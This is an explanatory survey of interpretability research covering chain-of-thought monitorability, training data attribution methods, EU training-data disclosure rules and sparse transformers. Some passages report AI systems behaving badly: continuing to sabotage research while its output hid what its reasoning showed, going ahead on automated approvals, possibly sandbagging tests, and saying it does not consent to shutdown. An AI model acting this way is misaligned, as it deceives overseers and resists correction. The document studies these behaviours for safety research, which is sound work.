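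Reasoning can also settle questions that actions leave open. A highly destructive action is usually easy to recognize, but if a model does badly on a test, its actions alone can't easily show whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user for permission before going further, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated, though its actions alone could have looked like the result of a misunderstanding.

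*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a similar case. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview take over partway through an attempt to compromise research. An early version continued the attempt 12% of the time and a later one 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were much more likely than those of the other models to conflict with its reasoning. So the written reasoning could reveal something the output concealed, even though training had accidentally been applied to that reasoning.

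The simplest proposal for preserving this source is to leave the reasoning out of the grading and check that the training code does leave it out. Another is to have models write more, since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. They also found that a monitor could recover some of the missing information if the model was asked follow-up questions and the monitor was shown its reasoning about them.

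OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra in a mode without reasoning. It is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in control, and looking for training that makes reasoning more informative without teaching models to hide things. Hase and Potts's method is one candidate, because it rewards informative reasoning instead of penalizing unwelcome content. But any reward for the text can train a model to write what the grader scores highly.

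OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the monitorability of written reasoning a core goal of the company's research. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept further losses in monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. These could include reading activations or training models to confess. *Astra is hard to monitor* says the whole industry has to avoid a race to the bottom on monitorability.

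Outside researchers can use written reasoning only if developers let them see it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two days but could not read Sol's. It therefore had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when it measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

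## Estimating which training examples shaped an answer

Training data attribution aims to estimate how a model's output would change if a particular example had been absent from training. For instance, it could help identify which parts of the training data taught a model to refuse a request. The model's written reasoning may explain why it refused, but it can't show which training examples led to the refusal.

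The direct way to measure how a training example affected an answer is to delete the example, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the outputs. But a pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents, so testing each one would take billions of training runs, and even one run of a large model is a major expense. Researchers therefore try to estimate the effect from the model they already have.

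### Predicting a deletion from slopes

Influence functions are a technique from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. They start from a smaller change than deletion. Imagine that training counted the loss on one example, z, slightly more than before, by an amount ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (average loss on the training data + ε · L(z, θ))

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how much the loss on z changes as each weight changes. If training has reached a minimum, the average loss has no slope in any direction. The extra term tilts the surface, and the weights slide until the curvature of the average loss cancels the tilt. The Hessian, H, is the table that records this curvature, with one row and one column per weight. For each unit of ε, the weights move by about −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying this by the slope of the loss on a query q gives the influence of z on q:

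effect of upweighting z on the loss for q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each of N training examples counts for 1/N of the average, so deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

We can test this method on a model with a single weight, θ, that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 9. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the best estimate is θ = 4. At that point the gradient for the example 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and the curvature is 1, so upweighting 9 raises the estimate by 5 per unit of ε. Deleting 9 corresponds to ε = −⅓, which should move the estimate by 5 × (−⅓), or about −1.67, to 2.33. The actual estimate without 9 is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

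For a query of 2, the error is more obvious. The loss on the query is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 and its gradient is 2, so the influence of 9 is −2 × 1 × (−5) = 10. Multiplying by −⅓ gives a predicted fall in loss of 3.33, which is impossible because the loss is 2 and can't go below zero. The loss actually falls to ½(1.5 − 2)² = 0.125, a drop of 1.875.

The formula has two sources of error here. It doesn't account for 1 and 2 each counting for half of the average once 9 is gone, so it moves the estimate only two thirds as far as it should. It also treats the query's loss as a straight line, although the loss flattens out near its minimum. Both errors shrink when each example is a small part of the data. If the training set held a thousand copies of each number and a researcher deleted a single 9, the predicted change in loss would be within 0.01% of the real one.

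### What breaks in a neural network

Language models are trained on enough data to make those two errors tiny, but they violate the assumption that training ends at a single lowest point of the loss. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, at a point where the loss surface can curve downwards in some directions.

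Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoid both problems by replacing H with an approximation that always has an inverse. The formula now estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to do better or worse on z, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs on other data. This adjustment is much more local than retraining from scratch, and the researchers expect the estimates to miss larger effects, such as an example that helps a new circuit form during training. They checked their estimates against the effects of this adjustment but left open how well those effects match what happens in training.

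Randomness in training also makes attribution difficult, because two runs on the same data can produce different models, for instance if the data came in a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that most attribution methods can therefore predict only how retrained models would behave on average. But an investigator usually wants to know about one specific model.

### Making the calculation affordable

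The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute. A single feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 59 million weights, so its part of the Hessian alone would have more than three quadrillion entries. Grosse's group used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two much smaller tables. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. For the Llama matrix, these tables would have about 220 million entries in total.

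This let the researchers apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million, for image models. They left out the attention layers, which may not affect the estimates much. In a test on a tiny model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention held 25% of the analysed parameters but contributed only 14.5% of the total influence.

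Once the Hessian is tractable, computing the training gradients takes the most compute, because every candidate document needs its own. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all of a model's pretraining data for one query takes about as much compute as pretraining. They processed about 80 queries together to share the computation, and even then searched only a sample of 5 million documents.

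Saving the gradients for later queries takes too much space. According to Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model for just 10,000 examples would fill about 140 terabytes. Many methods therefore compress each gradient into a short list of numbers in a way that roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. Ran and colleagues' method, RISE, also drops most of the network. It uses only the matrix that scores the tokens after the last layer, whose gradient at one position has a simple form:

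gradient = (predicted probabilities − correct token) × (final state)ᵀ

The model already computes the probabilities and the final state when it reads a text, so RISE needs no separate gradient calculation. RISE compresses both factors and adds a second version of the first factor that treats words with similar meanings as similar. In a small demonstration, this helped match "The cat is sleeping on the blanket" with "Feline dozing on coverlet".

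RISE took about five minutes to index 5,000 examples for OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, while two methods that use full gradients ran out of memory. In that small pool, RISE was very good at finding planted examples containing the phrase "Howdy!". In a harder search, where Ran and colleagues added a million ordinary web documents, only 5.9% of RISE's top ten results were correct, compared with 3.0% for a keyword search. Both tests measure whether a method finds examples with a known label, not whether those examples changed the model.

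Another way to save computation is to train the model briefly on the answer and measure how its loss on each training document changes. This works because the influence formula gives the same number if q and z trade places. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) makes two copies of the model, then trains one for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A document's score is the size of the difference between its losses under the two copies. This method requires no gradients for the training documents, but it does require running both copies on the whole corpus.

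When Berdoz and colleagues' model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", the top-ranked passage contained that exact phrase. To score the method more generally, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. With 20 passages from Wikipedia, the average change was 77%, compared with 68% for a keyword search and 9% for random passages. With only the top passage, the keyword search did better. On a second model, trained on old books and tested on writing style, the new method did far better than the keyword search. The score counts changes in either direction, so a passage can score well by making the answer either more or less likely. Both were small GPT-2-style models, and the researchers tried full retraining for only four answers.

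### Checking predictions by retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method by checking how well it predicts the effect of removing training examples. They train models on many subsets of the data, each missing, say, a random 1% of the examples, and measure each model's loss on the query. The attribution method predicts the same losses without any retraining, usually by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples. Its score, called the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted and real losses.

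Validating attributions by retraining takes a lot of computing power, even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours for this step.

MAGIC has by far the best results on this test. It treats training as a long chain of small updates, each depending on the previous state of the model and the examples in that step. It works backwards from the final loss on the query through every update, adding up how much that loss would have changed if each example had been weighted slightly more. This gives the exact slope for the actual training run, without needing a Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness, including the order of the data, to make the question well defined.

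The researchers tested MAGIC on the small model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the real losses after the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data. Predictions from two older methods, one of them EK-FAC, were no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the slope describes only small changes.

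Each query takes as much compute as three to five complete training runs, although it covers every training example at once. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a frontier model. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and standard procedures often have to be adjusted first. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom tested only fine-tuning.

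Pretraining is much harder. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) use a method similar to pooled blood testing, in which a lab tests mixed samples and works out who is infected from which pools are positive. They assign each training example to several overlapping subsets. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment to the model's activations that improves its predictions on that subset while barely changing them on other text. They then test every adjustment on the query and look for a small number of training examples that could explain which adjustments helped. If the adjustments for subsets 3, 17 and 40 help, and one document belongs to all three, that document gets a high score.

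The researchers pretrained four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and compared methods on 500 queries:

| Method | Basis for the estimate | Score, 897-million-parameter model | Hours needed, 1.38-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Adjustments learned for subsets | 0.160 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | Text representations trained for attribution | 0.144 | 116.1 (estimated) |
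| LoGRA | Compressed gradients | 0.114 | 52.3 (estimated) |
| GTE | General-purpose text representations | 0.103 | 3.0 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.086 | 8.3 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Counting shared words scores more than half as high as STRIDE without using the model. On a smaller model fine-tuned on four datasets, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40, and AirRep beat it on two. These scores aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's 0.97 because the training tasks and tests differ.

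STRIDE also assumes that only a small fraction of the corpus matters for each query. This may not always hold, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread over many sequences, even though some matter much more than others.

Low accuracy makes individual results hard to interpret. When OLMo-2-7B, another open model, gave a defiant answer to a question about being shut down, STRIDE traced the answer to advice for federal contractors on coping with a US government shutdown. The model may have learned from that document, but a method that often ranks documents wrongly could easily produce such a match because of a shared word. Nobody retrained the model without the document to check.

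How accurate these estimates need to be depends on their purpose. Dagli and colleagues used several methods to choose fine-tuning data for 66 tasks. Data chosen with STRIDE led to much better results than random data, but data chosen by word overlap did almost as well. Success at choosing useful data is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the causes of a particular answer.

### From shared words to shared ideas

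Retraining a large pretrained model to see how individual training examples affect it is infeasible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate those effects. Grosse and colleagues took a conversation in which an AI assistant says it does not consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning, then searched for the training sequences that most influenced this reply in two models.

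For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences included a passage about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and one about an Israeli coalition government. They had little in common with the conversation except words such as "existing" and "continue". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal is about to lose its human crew. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These two passages had few words in common with the reply but shared its theme of wanting to go on living.

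The researchers saw the same shift towards more abstract connections in mathematics, programming and text in other languages. They also found that role-playing, including the refusal to be shut down, was influenced mostly by training examples that showed or described similar behaviour. They take this to mean that the model was imitating what it had read, not following a sophisticated plan. This is reasonable evidence about where the refusal came from, but the influence estimates covered only pretraining, and the assistant in the conversation had also been fine-tuned.

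The researchers were surprised that a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A passage that names a country and then its capital could help a model complete "The capital of France is", but one that names the capital first would have almost no influence. So even the larger models' learning seems less abstract than the Hal example suggests.

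Ruis and colleagues studied reasoning in two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. If the models solved problems by recalling answers, documents containing those answers should have ranked highly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

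The documents that most influenced the mathematics answers tended to show how to do something. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures from examples of similar reasoning. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming material, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance. It was also common among the documents that made the answers less likely, so code did not always help.

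The researchers acknowledge that the small sample of pretraining data they searched might have missed rare documents that influence reasoning the most. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the sample did include documents with answers to many of the intermediate steps, and these did not rank highly.

### Shared skill or shared format?

Worked slope problems share a layout as well as a procedure. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. They then compared the gradients for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

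Different tasks with the same kind of answer format had an average similarity of about 0.4 after correcting for noise, while the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about 0. The researchers also examined data that an earlier method, LESS, had selected to improve performance on a multiple-choice test. Examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the original pool.

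The influence scores may still be correct, since training on examples in the right format often improves results, as Kim and colleagues point out. But an influential example doesn't necessarily teach a relevant skill.

It is less clear how far this undermines the findings about pretraining. Kim's group compared the gradients of fine-tuning examples without the Hessian correction, while Ruis's group used that correction on pretraining documents. Ruis's group also tested control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. However, the format of the reasoning steps seemed to explain some of the correlation. Their conclusion about procedures is plausible, but it needs a test that varies the procedure and the format separately.

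*Under the Influence* (2026) makes the broader criticism that studies of pretraining data, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. This seems a little harsh, since Ruis's group searched the top documents for answers and formulas. But the group tested removal only on fine-tuning data, where removing influential documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones did.

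Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by teaching a model things it could not have learned anywhere else. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on fictitious facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. Attribution got worse when several documents repeated the same fact or when the data included misleading documents. The decisive evidence usually took up only a small part of a document, and standard methods diluted it by averaging over the whole text. Pretraining data is full of repetition, so these problems are probably worse there.

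### Finding the data behind bad behaviour

Attribution has been most convincing in fine-tuning experiments, where it is practical to remove the suspected examples and train again. One behavior studied this way is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced this effect in every setting tested. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could produce a much more "evil" model than training on all the data. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on the selected part gave scores roughly ten times as high. A developer who tested only the model trained on all the data could easily have missed how harmful some of it was.

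*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that influence scores could pick out data that raised or lowered misalignment, but it could not explain what made the worst examples so harmful. An example's score correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the example was, but filtering on those two qualities worked less well than filtering on the score. The most influential examples differed between models, so a list of harmful examples made for one model may not work for another.

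These successes don't guarantee that the scores will predict the effect of every change to the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

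## Finding the documents behind an answer

Influence estimates are too slow and unreliable to be used for showing chatbot users where a sentence came from. A simpler approach is to search the training data for documents that contain what the model wrote. The search can take only seconds, but a document that contains a statement is not necessarily the one that caused the model to make it.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo once wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The search tool described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) found ten training documents with those exact words. Deleting any one of them would probably not have changed the answer, because the model could have learned the fact from the other nine. It may also have learned the fact from documents that word it differently, which a search for the exact phrase would miss.

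### Matching the exact words

For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches all the training data, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading through that much text for every response would take far too long, so the researchers sorted it in advance. They built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows. If the whole training set were "to be or not to be", the list would be:

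1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

To find out how much of "not to worry" occurs in this text, a program looks up where the phrase would go in the list, which is between entries 3 and 4. In a sorted list, the longest match is always with one of the two neighbours, so the program only has to check those. Here the longest match is "not to", from entry 3.

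The program finds the right place in the list by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace runs this search starting from every token of the response in parallel and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

Many of the remaining matches are everyday phrases. To filter them out, the program gives each passage a score:

score = frequency of first token × frequency of second token × …

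A low score means the passage is long, contains rare words, or both. The program keeps the lowest-scoring passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the response, giving rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the passages and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds.

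The ranking is only moderately good. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert gave the top document an average of 1.90 for relevance and the top five an average of 1.43. Later adjustments improved the top five somewhat, according to a model judge. These ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it influenced the response.

A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the response, or even as citations for it. When OLMo solved a math competition problem, one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. The match alone doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or worked it out.

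A missing match doesn't show that the model wrote something new. For example, renaming the variables in code breaks up passages that would otherwise match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method at finding the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

Matches may also occur in the least interesting parts of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably very short, which would explain some of the difference, but we still learn little from exact matching about why the model decided as it did.

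### Decoys that keep the topic

A better search would find documents that support an answer, whatever their wording. To test such a search, researchers need to know the answer's true source. For one early benchmark, described in *TRAK* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a model on a set of abstracts and used only the questions that it could answer afterwards but not before.

In *DataDignity*, Microsoft researchers Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) went further by inventing the facts. They had language models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the collection and asked them five short questions about each article.

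The researchers also made decoys, which they call anti-documents. If an article said that an invented painter was born in a certain village, its decoy would keep the painter's name, the style and much of the wording, but omit or change the birthplace. A search that matches only the topic would rank the decoy highly, although it doesn't support the answer. Paraphrases that kept the facts counted as correct sources.

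The most successful method was a small network that scores how well a document fits a response, using the model's activations and ordinary representations of the text. Training increases the true source's share of the total:

share = e^(score of source) ÷ (e^(score of source) + sum of e^(score) over wrong documents)

If the source scores 2 and a single decoy scores 1, the source's share is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the gap between their scores grows from 1 to 3, the share rises to 0.95. Training with decoys forces the network to use the details that distinguish them from the source.

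A second method, SteerFuse, needs no such training. It compares the activations a document produces with the directions for the words in the answer, then combines the result with a text search. The researchers compared both methods with the best of eleven text searches, chosen separately for each model and kind of question. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a correct source was among the top ten results:

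| How the researchers asked | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced, with a key | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Question inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Question surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect question | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Even the trained network failed on more than four in five indirect questions. The search was also far easier than a real one, because it covered only a few thousand invented articles and their variants, and the network had trained on other articles of the same kind. Most of SteerFuse's advantage over ranking by activations alone came from the text search, and activations contributed little except when the researchers had replaced the content words.

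Any faithful version of an article counts as correct, so the score can't show which copy the model learned the fact from. The researchers describe a high rank as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim".

### Teaching a model to name the dataset

A developer who discovers a harmful answer may only need to know which dataset to fix. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained models to name it. They gave each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary, and trained on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and response. The other has a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. The training loss combines the two:

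loss = error on the ordinary response + β × error on the response and tag with the marker

β sets the weight of the second form. After training, users get ordinary responses, and a developer who adds the marker also gets a tag.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B with five datasets, including medical questions, harmful requests and facts about invented authors. On questions left out of training, the two models identified the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time, averaged over the datasets. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters scored 98.0% and 98.6%.

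The classifier has no access to the larger model's internals, so it must recognise each dataset from the text. The tagged models could be doing the same. Their accuracy rose to 100% on reworded questions about the invented authors, but the topic alone would be enough to identify their dataset. The score also measures only whether the tag matches the dataset a test question came from, not whether removing that dataset would change the answer.

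Harder tests were more favourable to DebugLM. When the researchers turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, DebugLM remained accurate, though it could still use the question, while the outside methods had only a single letter to work with and did very badly. DebugLM also beat the other methods when the researchers gave separate tags to 199 invented authors and 14 categories of harmful content. For answers that drew on two sources, the models output both tags nearly every time, but the scoring was lenient. The researchers sampled ten responses and counted a success if both tags appeared somewhere, with no penalty for wrong ones.

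Developers can also use the tags to control the model. When a developer put a dataset's tag in front of a prompt, the model refused nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost none of the others. But developers have to include the tags in training and can't add them to a finished model. Mo and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

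### English prompts, Russian replies

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic and other languages. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In a conversation that led to a Russian reply, the NLA's text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English.

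The user's mention of vodka does not seem to have triggered the Russian reply. The NLA's text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often each language appeared in the NLA's text. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This shows that the NLA was not producing names of foreign languages at random.

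The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected it had learned this from faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such data.

They predicted the fault before they found it, which is good evidence for their explanation. Retraining without the faulty pairs would be a more direct test. The pairs probably caused the Russian reply without containing anything like it, so a search for matching text would have been little help. The fault was in the combination of prompt and reply, each of which could look normal by itself.

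### What outsiders can see

Anthropic could check its explanation because it had the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's weights contain no links back to the data, so researchers can connect the two only if developers disclose both. OLMoTrace would work on any language model, but only for someone who has that model's full training data.

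The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must disclose:

| Subject | Required information |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |
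| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Total amount of text | One of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |

Developers don't have to list individual works in the summary, so a newspaper might learn that a developer had crawled its site, but not which articles ended up in the training data. A small site might not appear at all, and the European Commission only recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted sites. The summary also doesn't have to cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering.

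Many developers have been slow to publish even this much. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. By December there were 80, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades them. It lists another 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one, including Claude Opus 4.6. Summaries for several small European projects got top marks, while those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got a D+ for usefulness.

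AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they had used, so outsiders couldn't check which pages that version contained.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California also has a disclosure law, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's filing under it as a short summary.

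Better enforcement would solve only part of the problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that many disclosure rules don't require the information needed to achieve their goals. This seems true of the EU's summaries, which are meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights but don't show whether a developer used a particular work.

A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, faced this difficulty in a lawsuit against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical. But he accepted that the chatbot had presumably retrieved the articles to answer users' questions.

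### Proving that a text was used

Outsiders without access to the training data can still test the model by asking it to complete a passage from a book. Success suggests that the model has memorised the passage. But as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, the model might have learned parts of a protected work from other documents that mention it.

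Most training text isn't memorised word for word, so other tests score each text, for instance by how well the model predicts it. A high score for one text is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because some texts are easy to predict anyway. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, instead proposes a way to identify a set of training texts while limiting the expected share of mistakes in that set.

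The method compares each candidate with texts that the model definitely hasn't seen. In its standard form, the comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen texts)

Suppose a publisher tests 100 articles against 999 unseen texts. If four unseen texts score at least as high as a given article, its p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. The method also estimates how many of the 100 articles were in the training data and uses that estimate to adjust the p-values. If the estimate is 40, it could multiply each p-value by 0.6, the estimated share of unseen articles.

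It then uses a standard statistical procedure to select articles while keeping the expected share of mistakes to 10%. The procedure finds the largest number k such that the k-th smallest adjusted p-value is no more than 0.1 × k ÷ 100. If k is 30, the publisher gets a list of 30 articles. The guarantee is an average over many such tests, so this list could contain more than three mistakes, and the publisher can't tell which articles they are.

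The guarantee also depends on having suitable unseen texts. Articles written after the model's training are unseen, but they may mention new people and events, which could make them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training. The older articles would then seem more familiar to the model than they are. Even a correct result would show only that the model trained on an article, not that the article influenced any particular answer.

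### What authors and users want from attribution

Wührl and colleagues argue that no single kind of attribution suits everyone. A novelist may want to be paid when a company trains a model on their book, while an academic may be happy to provide papers for free in return for citations. Users may want to avoid accidental plagiarism or check whether a source is reliable.

The framework distinguishes three reasons to credit a source: the output resembles it, it influenced the model, or the developer used it. OLMoTrace searches for resemblance, and influence functions estimate influence. Use is the easiest to establish if developers cooperate, and could be enough reason to credit a dataset that is free to use with acknowledgement.

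The researchers want the people and companies affected by each use of a model to agree on what attribution should achieve before anyone chooses a method. They also suggest rules for which sources to show first. Common phrases and facts would need no credit. Among similar sources, the oldest would come first, so that nobody could gain credit by copying. Sources whose wider context also resembles the output would rank higher, and any remaining ties would be broken at random.

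The researchers imagine, for example, a writing assistant that warns users when a suggestion closely resembles an unusual element of an existing story. The story's author would get a small payment when the warning appeared and a larger one if the user kept the suggestion. The assistant would need a fast way to search the training data for similar plots and characters. The researchers know of only one tool that shows users matching snippets from a model's training data, and it finds only exact matches.

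A group representing 99% of Danish news organisations avoids this problem in its deal with ProRata, a company that promises on its website to share half of its revenue with content partners. The deal covers articles that ProRata's system retrieves to answer a question. The system can record which articles it retrieved, so nobody has to trace the answer back to training data.

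## Building models that are easier to read

Some researchers change a network's training or architecture to make it easier to understand, rather than trying to interpret it once it is finished. The usual objection is that readable models will always be less capable than ordinary ones. The measured penalty so far ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing power, depending largely on how much of the model becomes readable.

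### Setting most connections to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so even a simple behaviour can involve a huge number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most of the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, so training tends to keep concepts separate.

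The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and single numbers in the residual stream, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

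1. At the opening mark, the first feed-forward layer computes two numbers. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

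Across the tasks, an ordinary model that predicted text equally well had circuits about 16 times as large as the sparse ones. Removing the few nodes in a sparse circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so it was not relying on some other mechanism.

The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit is that they used it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out the second bracket on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

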